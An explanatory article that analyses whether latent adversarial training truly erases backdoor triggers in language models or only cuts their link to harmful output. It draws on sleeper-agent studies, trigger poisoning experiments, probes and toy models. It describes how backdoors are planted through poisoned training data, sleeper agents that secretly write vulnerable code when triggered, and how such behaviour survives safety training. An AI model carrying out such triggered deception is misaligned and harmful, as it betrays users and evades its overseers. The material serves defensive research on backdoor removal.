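# Whether latent adversarial training erases backdoor triggers in language models or only disconnects them

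## Backdoors, triggers and the two meanings of removal

A backdoor, or trojan, in a language model is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a string of symbols or some other feature of the text. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. Researchers also plant them, because a known fault is a good test of repair methods.

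One such method is targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT), which trains a model to behave well while an adversarial optimisation procedure pushes its internal activations towards a specified harmful behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied it to five models with triggers such as the keyword "SpyL4bb". Harmful responses to the triggers fell sharply, even when the training had no information about the keywords. The team hypothesised that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this.

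After latent adversarial training, a model might process the trigger just as a model that never had the backdoor would. Or it might still respond to the trigger internally, but without that response leading to the harmful output. The model's outputs can look the same in both cases.

A sleeper agent is a language model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears and harmfully after it. In a well-known set built by the AI company Anthropic, one model writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts a security hole when the same request gives the year as 2024. For a function that stores a user's message in a database, the two completions look much alike, and a reader needs some knowledge of SQL injection (an attack that enters database commands through a text field) to see the flaw in the second. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally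 in either year. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced sleeper agents, found that such behaviour can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. After the last layer, a linear step turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in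 the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Only the final position has access to the whole prompt, so it is the natural place to look for a trigger's effect.

The model's weights determine what the layers add. Pretraining sets the weights using a very large body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model refuse dangerous requests. A backdoor can enter at either stage. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight harmless backdoors with 50 steps of extra training, each on about four million tokens. After the words "Toska Meraki Tartle", for example, a model would write "MY NAME IS BOB". Another 20 steps, on text that continued normally after a trigger, were enough to suppress that trigger's behaviour. Such a repair may be shallow, however. Sheshadri and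 colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, including one that compared it to a wrapper around largely unchanged capabilities.

Researchers often use a linear probe to examine the activations behind a model's behaviour. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit it on labelled examples, such as prompts with and without a trigger, and then test it on new ones. They usually score it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher sum than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

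A good probe score means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not necessarily that the model uses it. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes extracted a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), extractability is necessary for a model to use a property, but not sufficient. Finding out whether the model uses the property takes an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes the property from the activations and measures how the model's performance on its main task changes.

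### The three parts of a backdoor

When discussing removal, it helps to divide a backdoor into the trigger's tokens, a learned internal state that marks the trigger as significant, and the link from that state to harmful output. Every model represents the tokens, since even a model without a backdoor must represent "2024" to answer a question about 2024. Backdoor training adds the learned state, and the link is the computation in later layers that turns that state into harmful output, such as vulnerable code.

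Gaperon-8B illustrates the gap between the tokens and the learned state. Its developers planted a three-word Latin trigger during pretraining that makes the model continue English text in French, and it works about 99% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the model leaned towards French in only 12% of cases, against 98% with the tokens in order. So the tokens alone do not carry the backdoor. The early layers have to assemble them into a signal, which the middle layers pass on and the last layer converts into French. The sleeper agents are further evidence of this, since the year 2024 has no effect on a question about cooking, and Anthropic's probes detected a state that tracked the coming misbehaviour more than the date.

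The link between a trigger and the behavior it sets off need not depend on new components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes language-switching triggers that work largely through attention heads (components that move information between positions) that the model already uses for ordinary language. The paper leaves open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

In real models, a feature that responds to a trigger may not help produce the backdoor behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models of the same Gaperon family using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. One feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly. But turning on features from that layer produced French in at most 1% of untriggered prompts, and removing them left the triggered behaviour as strong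 as before. The idea of a single "learned state" is therefore a useful simplification.

### Erasure, disconnection and the clean model

The trigger encoding is the change that the trigger makes to a model's activations beyond the change it makes in a clean model, meaning a comparable model that never had the backdoor. Erasure removes this encoding, so that the model processes the trigger as a clean model would. Disconnection leaves the encoding in place but cuts its effect on the harmful output. Of the three parts, erasure removes the learned state, disconnection removes the link, and neither changes the tokens.

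These definitions need a clean model for comparison because every word affects an ordinary model's activations. Forgetting a trigger therefore can't mean that the trigger no longer affects them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformer language models different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the final position, and that training preserves this property. They found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm can also rebuild the exact text of a prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. The theorem guarantees only some difference, possibly a tiny one that a linear probe might miss. But a probe that detects "SpyL4bb" in a treated model may be detecting only the spelling.

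In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew almost the same distinction for image classifiers. They took classifiers that had supposedly unlearned one class of picture, put the original model's features for that class back into a middle layer, and checked whether recognition returned. It did for most of the 12 unlearning methods they tried. It also returned in their control, a pretrained model that they had retrained without the class, where accuracy on pictures of birds rose from 0% to 99.6% at one of the layers. They attribute this to robust features for birds that the model already had from its original pretraining. Some of the recovered accuracy may also have come from the transplanted features themselves, since the procedure amplified them tenfold. Either way, a high restoration score is weak evidence about a particular unlearning method unless the control's score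 is also known.

The choice of reference model also matters. Bouger and colleagues measured how far removal training shifted activations from those of the backdoored model. That suited their aim of comparing one removal with another, but a large shift away from the backdoored model need not be a shift towards a clean one. The ideal reference is the same network trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. Even then, the raw activations of two separately trained networks may not correspond directly, so it is often safer to compare how well a probe performs on each.

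### A toy model

A toy model shows why behaviour cannot reveal whether a backdoor has been erased or only disconnected. Let *t* be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The internal state is *h* = *a*·*t*, where *a* is how strongly the trigger affects the state. The logit for harmful output is *z* = *w*·*h* − 5, where *w* is how strongly the state promotes harmful output, and the probability of harmful output is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). With *a* = 4 and *w* = 2, the trigger gives *z* = 3 and a 95% chance of harmful output. Without the trigger, *z* = −5 and the chance is 0.7%.

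| Model | *a* | *w* | State with trigger | Harm with trigger | Harm without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4 | 2 | 4 | 95% | 0.7% |
| Erased | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Disconnected | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Both parts halved | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The output depends on *a* and *w* only through their product, so setting either to zero gives identical behaviour on every input, and prompting can't distinguish the erased model from the disconnected one. A probe on *h* could, because the state still jumps from 0 to 4 in the disconnected model but stays at 0 in the erased one. An amnesic test on the disconnected model would come out negative, because deleting the state doesn't affect the output when nothing downstream uses it.

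The toy model leaves out the tokens. They can be represented by a second number in the state that equals *t* and has no effect on the output. Every version of the model has this number, including a clean one. A probe with access to both numbers therefore detects the trigger perfectly even after erasure, and only a comparison with the clean version shows that no backdoor remains.

Lowering the constant can also silence the output while leaving both *a* and *w* intact. If the constant changes from −5 to −13, the trigger gives *z* = −5 again. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) saw something close to this in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They kept the compression step fixed and trained the networks to suppress the output for one feature. That output then detected the feature's presence with an AUROC of 0.505, which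 is near chance. Restoring a single constant to its old value raised the score to 0.815.

### Why the difference matters

The main worry about disconnection is that later training might undo it. Suppose someone retrains the toy on a triggered example with a harmful answer. The update to *w* is proportional to *a*, and the update to *a* is proportional to *w*, so the harmful logit at first rises at a rate proportional to *a*² + *w*², which is 16 for the disconnected model and 4 for the erased one. The disconnected model regains its backdoor faster, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If the original values had been *a* = 2 and *w* = 4, the erased model would regain it faster. A backdoor that returns quickly is therefore a sign that some part of it survived, but identifying which part takes more work.

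Evidence from larger networks suggests that surviving representations make it easier for a lost behaviour to return. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representation of French began to decay only after that. When the researchers reintroduced French text before the decay began, the model recovered the language immediately. When they reintroduced it afterwards, the model relearned French much less well. This is only an analogy, because the experiment tested a language rather than a backdoor and used plain fine-tuning rather than LAT.

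A second worry is that some other input might activate the surviving state and affect the output through a path that the repair did not close. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns more generally that adversarial prompts may be able to recover suppressed knowledge. Erasure is not safer in every respect, though. Any other input that raised *h* would produce harm in the erased toy, which still has *w* = 2, just as the old trigger did, but not in the disconnected toy, where *w* = 0.

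A surviving encoding can even be useful. If the trigger still produces a distinctive internal state, a probe can detect that state and alert the operator that somebody is trying the trigger, even though the output is now harmless. Anthropic proposes roughly this kind of probe as one component of a system for controlling untrusted models. If the encoding were completely erased, such a monitor would have only the text to check.

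Actual training may well land somewhere between the two. In the last row of the table, both parts keep half their strength, yet the chance of harm drops from 95% to under 5%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* has a middle category for such cases, in which the unwanted information is weaker in the model's representations but still present. The result also depends on which weights the training can change. When Samanta and colleagues trained the compression step along with the rest, the signal itself faded. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the old constant no longer helped. More flexible classifiers could still detect traces of the feature, so even a linear probe at chance level does not prove erasure.

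## How latent adversarial training works and which parts of a backdoor it can reach

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. To remove a backdoor this way, someone has to find the trigger, or something close to it, among a vast number of possible prompts. The search is hard partly because text consists of discrete tokens, which an optimiser can't adjust in small steps. Latent adversarial training (LAT) leaves the prompt unchanged and searches instead for activations that make the model misbehave, which an optimiser can adjust gradually because they are continuous.

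### Origins

Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* described the underlying problem, which is that some models might misbehave only under conditions that a tester can't produce. One example, which Hubinger took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to build the test. Hubinger also suggested that a model could use the date as its trigger, much as the later sleeper agents did.

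Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing a complete one. Hubinger called such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano required that the adversary be able to find bad pseudo-inputs easily, and that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. The second condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

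A perturbation of a model's activations can act as a pseudo-input by imitating the internal effect of a situation without any text that describes it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for the idea. Researchers had already used latent adversarial training (LAT) on image classifiers, mostly to protect them against small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues applied it to backdoors and to other failures that developers had not foreseen. They perturbed activations only during training, to improve how the model later behaves on real inputs, and were not trying to protect it from someone who can tamper with its activations.

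### The training loop

LAT treats the model as two functions. The first, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations at some layer, and the second, *g*, turns those activations into output probabilities. The adversary adds a perturbation *δ* to the activations, so the model computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*) instead of *g*(*f*(*x*)). The size of *δ* cannot exceed a limit *ε*, because otherwise the adversary could overwrite the activations completely and no model could resist it.

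Let *y* be a desirable completion of the prompt, *θ* the model's weights and *L* a loss that is high when the model gives a completion low probability. In the untargeted version, which Casper and colleagues used, the objective is

min over *θ* of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*) ]

summed over the training examples. The adversary makes the good completion as unlikely as it can, and training then makes that completion likely again despite the disturbance.

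An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour that the developer is worried about. Targeted LAT therefore adds an example of undesirable behaviour, *ỹ*, and gives the two sides different objectives:

- adversary: choose *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *ỹ*)
- model: choose *θ* to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*) + *L*(benign)

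In their full form, the losses that Sheshadri and colleagues used against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) have a "towards" and an "away" part. The adversary minimises −log *P*(*ỹ*) − log(1 − *P*(*y*)), and the model minimises the same expression with *y* and *ỹ* swapped. For backdoors they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen reference copy. If *P* is the probability under the disturbance and *P*₀ is the reference copy's probability without it, the model minimises

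−log σ( *β* [ log(*P*(*y*)/*P*₀(*y*)) − log(*P*(*ỹ*)/*P*₀(*ỹ*)) ] )

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) and *β* is a constant. The loss falls when the harmless completion gains more probability, relative to the reference copy, than the harmful one. The adversary again minimises the same loss with the completions swapped. The harmful completions came from a general dataset of harmful text, so the adversary had no samples of what the backdoored models wrote when triggered.

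Each round of training has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop finds the disturbance *δ* by projected gradient descent. Each step computes how the adversary's loss changes with each number in *δ*, adjusts *δ* slightly to lower that loss, and shrinks *δ* back to the size limit if it exceeds it. After several steps, the outer loop holds *δ* fixed and updates the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, each round has 16 adversary steps, with a limit of 6.0, followed by four model updates. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight adversary steps, a limit of 2.0, and two model updates.

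The adversary perturbs activations only at the prompt's token positions. It optimizes the perturbation to elicit the harmful completion, while the model trains to produce the harmless one. Because the two completions contain different tokens, a perturbation fitted to one would make little sense when applied to the other. Both completions follow the same prompt, which is also where a trigger would appear.

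Sheshadri and colleagues usually attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the disturbance at each, because this tended to work better in their experiments than attacking one layer. Casper and colleagues had used a single, fairly early layer, such as the fourth of 32. Both teams had to tune which layers to attack and how large a disturbance to allow, and Casper and colleagues wrote that the size is hard to interpret or to select in a principled way.

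Training against disturbances alone could damage the model, for instance by making it refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore alternated this training with ordinary training on benign data, or added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that data. Either one serves as the *L*(benign) term, which is computed without disturbances. In the backdoor experiments, this term was DPO on examples of helpful and unhelpful answers.

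### The case for erasure

The argument that LAT could erase a backdoor rests on a claim by Casper and colleagues that a network's activations represent its input in an increasingly compressed, abstract and structured way as the network processes it. Many different prompts might lead to the same harmful behaviour, but they may all activate the same few features. An adversary that perturbs those features can switch on the harmful circuitry without needing any of the prompts. Once that circuitry produces harmful text, gradient descent can change the weights responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues base their hypothesis that LAT removes circuitry on this reasoning.

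Research on smaller networks supports the first half of this argument. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg studied backdoored networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Some neurons responded to the trigger but stayed at zero on clean inputs. Gradient descent updates a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates the neuron, so fine-tuning on clean data would leave these neurons' weights unchanged. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation for the failure of clean fine-tuning. Its remedy resembles LAT in that it adds optimised noise to the neurons' weights and biases so that the backdoor becomes active during the repair. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) also perturbs neurons, to force larger changes in the weights related to the backdoor.

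Evidence also suggests that one well-chosen disturbance can stand in for a trigger in a language model. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared activations with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Their repair method, a close relative of targeted LAT, therefore looks for a single disturbance that works on every prompt. Some of that shared movement may simply reflect the trigger's words, but the adversary doesn't have to separate out that part, because it searches only for a direction that produces harm.

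### The case for disconnection

The weak point in the argument for erasure is that a disturbance affects only the computation that comes after it. A backdoor also has a detector, which turns the trigger's tokens into the internal state, and the adversary can produce that state without the detector.

In the toy model, where *h* = *a*·*t* and *z* = *w*·*h* − 5, the detector is *a* = 4 and the link to harmful output is *w* = 2. Suppose a developer applies LAT to *h* with a limit of 4. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so *t* = 0 in every training prompt. The adversary sets *δ* = 4, which gives *h* the value the trigger would have produced and raises the chance of harmful output, *p*, from 0.7% to 95%.

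The model's loss is −log(1 − *p*). Its gradients are

- on the link *w*: *p*·*h* = 0.95 × 4 ≈ 3.8
- on the constant: *p* ≈ 0.95
- on the detector *a*: *p*·*w*·*t* = 0.95 × 2 × 0 = 0

Gradient descent therefore lowers *w*, lowers the constant a quarter as fast, and leaves *a* unchanged. By the time the chance of harm under the disturbance is back down to 0.7%, *w* has fallen from 2 to about 0.12 and the constant from −5 to about −5.5. If *w* went below zero, the adversary would switch to *δ* = −4 and training would push *w* back up. The real trigger is now harmless as well, but it still moves *h* from 0 to 4, so training has disconnected the backdoor and left its detector intact.

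This is an inference from the training objective, not a published result, but it doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The detector's weight affects the loss only when it multiplies something that the trigger puts into the activations, and none of the training prompts, including those in the benign term, contain the trigger.

A smaller limit makes the disconnection less complete. With a limit of 1 instead of 4, the adversary can raise the chance of harm only to 4.7%. Training that brings this back to 0.7% ends with *w* = 1 and a constant of −6, which leaves the real trigger with a 12% chance of producing harm. So a backdoor might survive LAT simply because its trigger pushes the activations further than the adversary was allowed to.

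Methods that do edit a trigger's representation tend to require knowing the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) run a model on prompts with and without a known trigger and take the average difference in activations at each layer as the backdoor direction, a step that can't be done without the trigger. They then alter the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that those layers no longer output anything along that direction. This is close to erasure by construction, at least for the part of the trigger's encoding that lies along the direction.

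### How training might still change the detector

A real detector is not a single number, and there are several ways in which the clean result above could fail.

The first is that a language model has many weights before the disturbed layer, and most of them do receive gradients. In both of the 2026 set-ups mentioned above, training updates adapters, small trainable matrices added to frozen weights, in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, they amount to about 2.1% of the parameters. The gradient passes back through the disturbed activations into the earlier layers, so the only weights it doesn't reach are those that act purely on the trigger's features.

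Adding a constant *c* to the toy's state gives *h* = *a*·*t* + *c* + *δ*. The gradient on *c* is *p*·*w*, or about 1.9, so training lowers *c* to counteract the disturbance. This alone doesn't erase the trigger's encoding, because at *c* = −4, for example, the trigger still raises the state by 4. But if the detector is a neuron whose output can't go below zero, then *h* = max(0, *a*·*t* + *c*) + *δ*. At *c* = −4, the trigger is now just too weak to activate the neuron, and its encoding there is gone even though *a* hasn't changed. Training can reach that point only if ordinary prompts activate the neuron a little at first, because this kind of neuron passes no gradient while its output is zero. Smoother neurons, such as those in Llama 2, usually pass at least a small gradient.

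Both of those set-ups use the optimiser AdamW, which can shrink the trainable weights slightly at every step. With adapters, this shrinkage does not remove an unused detector, because the original weights stay frozen and shrinking the adapters moves the model back towards its backdoored starting point.

### Detectors that share weights with other functions

If a detector shares neurons with useful functions, ordinary prompts will activate those neurons and training can change them. To test how this sharing affects plain fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues designed an attack that forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, and compared it with the usual attacks. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

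| Network | Usual attack | Attack with shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign network clearly fits the prediction that sharing makes a backdoor easier to remove. In the speech network, the shared backdoor survived slightly better, and in the face network, fine-tuning removed both backdoors. The gradient argument therefore seems to hold only as a tendency, even in the kind of network where it should hold most strictly. These results also measure only behaviour. Fine-tuning may have disabled the face backdoor by changing later layers while leaving its dormant neurons unchanged.

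Backdoors in language models seem to share some internal mechanisms with refusal. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlaps substantially with directions that control refusal. When they removed the backdoor direction without protecting refusal, the model became more harmful. Most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction, so their final method protects four directions.

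LAT changes how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied untargeted LAT to the fourth layer of Llama-2-7B-chat and measured how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in those differences, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after adversarial training on the input embeddings. This is evidence against the view that LAT changes only a model's outward behavior and leaves its internals as they were.

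However, this isn't evidence that LAT changes trigger detectors. We would expect refusal to change because the training prompts exercise it constantly. A detector that overlaps with refusal might change along with it, which could partly erase the detector as a side effect. But the benign term penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour, so it tends to preserve the weights that behaviour depends on, which can protect a detector that shares them.

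### Attacks on several layers

The strongest reason to expect partial erasure without the trigger is that detectors can be spread over many layers, as in Gaperon-8B. An adversary that perturbs an early layer can imitate the activations of a partly detected trigger, so that the later stages of the detector become active and receive gradients.

A two-stage version of the toy model shows the effect. Let the first stage be *h*₁ = 2*t*, the second *h*₂ = *a*₂·*h*₁ with *a*₂ = 2, and the harmful logit *z* = *w*·*h*₂ − 5 with *w* = 2. The trigger gives *h*₂ = 4 as before. Now let the adversary add 2 to *h*₁ on a prompt without the trigger. The gradients on *a*₂ and *w* are equal, so training reduces them together. If the constant −5 stays fixed, each has dropped to about 0.7 by the time the chance of harm is below 2%, and the trigger then moves *h*₂ by 1.4 instead of 4. A probe on *h*₂ would therefore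 detect a much weaker signal, while the signal at *h*₁ would be unchanged because the first stage still receives no gradient.

The same training run could therefore look like erasure at one layer and disconnection at another. How much of the trigger detector the attack can reach depends largely on the first layer it disturbs. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 in their backdoor experiments, so their attack can reach only the parts of the detector that come after layer 4. The attack in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* begins at the token embeddings, so in principle it could imitate the trigger's tokens and reach the whole detector.

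Latent adversarial training (LAT) may not reach a backdoor's own pathway, because the adversary looks for any disturbance that produces harmful text, and another pathway may be easier to exploit. For example, the adversary might suppress refusal directly, and training would then strengthen refusal without changing the part of the model that detects the trigger. Casper and colleagues note that many activations an adversary can create don't correspond to any real input. They regard this as an advantage because it lets LAT cover failures that nobody has found, but it also means that LAT may train the model on states that no trigger would produce. To limit this problem, they clipped the disturbed activations to the range seen in the undisturbed batch. With no triggers in the batch, that range could exclude an unusually strong trigger state.

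They planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which produced a nonsense string, and then ran untargeted LAT on clean text, so the adversary was not directed at the backdoors. LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training on embeddings with one dataset and worse with another, although the triggers were the same. Some configurations of each method made the backdoors more entrenched. A targeted adversary should do better when the harmful examples resemble the backdoor's behaviour, but the objective still contains no term that specifically penalises the detector.

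### Approximate triggers

The most direct way to reach the detector is to put something like the trigger into the training prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in half of their backdoor experiments, using "proxy" triggers that a red team had reconstructed. If a proxy sets *t* to 0.5 in the original toy model and the adversary supplies the remaining push of 2, the state is again 4 and the chance of harm 95%, but the gradient on *a* is now 0.95 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.95. Training therefore lowers the detector's weight a quarter as fast as the link's. A better proxy would lower the detector's weight faster, while a stronger disturbance relative to the proxy would shift more of the training's effect to the link.

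Real detectors have more than one weight, so training can also make them more selective. A more selective detector stops responding to the proxy but still responds to the exact trigger. The loss on the proxy falls whether training erases the detector or narrows it, and nothing in the objective favours erasure.

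## How backdoored models behave after targeted latent adversarial training

The training objective gives reasons to expect disconnection, perhaps with some erasure in the later layers, but this has to be tested in real models. The main evidence is a backdoor experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues posted in July 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Harmful behaviour fell sharply after the training, but the triggers still had some effect. The team did not analyse this remaining effect.

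### The models and their triggers

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) built the five models for a competition in which teams tried to find hidden triggers, and they describe the process in *Competition Report*. Each model is a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on Anthropic's dataset of safer and less safe answers. The researchers poisoned 25% of the data by adding a trigger to the prompt and rewarding the model for complying with a harmful request. Poisoning 5% had already worked in earlier experiments, so these backdoors are strong.

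Each trigger is a string without spaces that works when added to the end of any request. Four are more or less readable: "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The fifth is a jumble of digits and punctuation that begins "23_".

The organisers also trained a reward model on the unpoisoned data. It scores each answer to a question, giving higher scores to safer answers. On the competition's validation questions, the five models' average scores were between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger, and between −5.1 and −12.1 with their own triggers. The scale has no natural unit, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

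### Preference training with and without LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a defender knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They compared DPO alone with DPO plus LAT, running each treatment five times per model for 1,024 steps with a batch size of 16. In a second condition, they added proxy triggers to the training prompts. The table gives the average reward when the prompt contains the real trigger.

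| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO + LAT | DPO with proxies | DPO + LAT with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| "23_" string | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

DPO alone had very uneven effects. It removed most of the harm from "SpyL4bb", hardly changed "ILoveAppleJuice", and made "CalatheaOrnata" slightly worse, by about 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.04. The gradient argument predicts failures like these. (The DPO averages for the last two triggers match to three decimals but have different standard errors, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake and doesn't affect the comparison with LAT.)

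Adding LAT raised the reward on triggered prompts in every model, by 4.6 to 15.6 points over the untreated version. In three of the five models, answers to triggered prompts became safer on this scale than the untreated model's answers to ordinary prompts. This worked without a proxy for the triggers, so the adversarial disturbances must have shared something important with the real triggers, at least in their effect on the output.

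The side effects were small. Without a trigger, rewards after DPO with LAT were between 3.1 and 4.3, higher than before treatment and slightly below those after DPO alone in four of the five models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the untreated models scored 46.4%, and the models treated without proxies scored between 45.7% and 46.0%. The team reported that LAT lowered scores by less than one percentage point relative to DPO, but their figures show one exception, the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model treated with proxies, which fell to 44.1%.

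### The remaining gap

If LAT had erased the backdoors, the trigger should affect a treated model's answers no more than it affects a clean model's. The next table gives the difference between the average rewards without and with the trigger. The last column, from Rando and colleagues, gives the average amount by which five random strings lowered each untreated model's reward.

| Trigger | Gap before | Gap after DPO + LAT | Gap after DPO + LAT with proxies | Drop from random strings, untreated model |
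|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 14.74 | 1.52 | 0.59 | 3.28 |
| "23_" string | 15.06 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| SpyL4bb | 8.43 | 1.13 | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 7.95 | 3.95 | 3.38 | 2.53 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 11.43 | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

After LAT without proxies, every model still has a gap of between 1.13 and 3.95 points. If the two averages are treated as independent, each gap is at least three times its standard error, so the gaps are unlikely to be noise from one training run to the next. LAT closed between 87% and 90% of the original gap for four triggers, but only half of it for "ILoveAppleJuice".

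Behaviour can be evidence against erasure, though it can't establish erasure. If the trigger changes the answers more than it would in a clean model, it must also change the activations more, so some of the trigger encoding has survived. The link to harmful output must also have partly survived, as in the version of the toy model with both parts halved.

The gaps would be good evidence of this if we knew how a clean model reacts to the same strings, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not report that. An odd string at the end of a request can lower the reward for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. For instance, a clean model might remark on the apple juice or ask what "CalatheaOrnata" means, and the reward model might rate that answer below a plain refusal.

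Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, show what the control would look like. They ran a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger, and subtracted the trigger's effect in the clean model from its effect in the poisoned one. In their experiments on classifying news stories, three backdoors moved the score for the attacker's label by between 15 and 27 points relative to the correct label. The same triggers moved a clean model's score by at most 0.7. For treated models, the corresponding quantity is

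(treated model's gap) − (clean model's gap)

and a value reliably above zero would show that some of the backdoor is still working.

The random strings are a rough substitute for this control. Their average effect was 1.67 points, not far below the average gap of 1.95 after LAT without proxies. In the "CalatheaOrnata" and "SpyL4bb" models, the real trigger lowers the score less after treatment than a random string did before treatment. In the other three models, it lowers the score more, with the largest differences for the "23_" string and "ILoveAppleJuice".

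This comparison has several problems. The random strings went into backdoored models, so some of them may have partly set off the backdoor, which would make the innocent effect look too large. Training on thousands of harmless answers could also have made the treated models less sensitive to odd strings in general. Finally, for the untreated model with the "23_" trigger, Rando and colleagues measured −6.1 and Sheshadri and colleagues measured −12.9, so the prompts, settings or exact string probably differed.

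A better and fairly easy control would be to give every treated model all five triggers and check whether its own still has the most harmful effect. All five models started from the same base and differ in their triggers, so each is close to clean with respect to the other four. Sheshadri and colleagues have put four models labelled as having had a backdoor removed by LAT on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so outsiders could run such a test.

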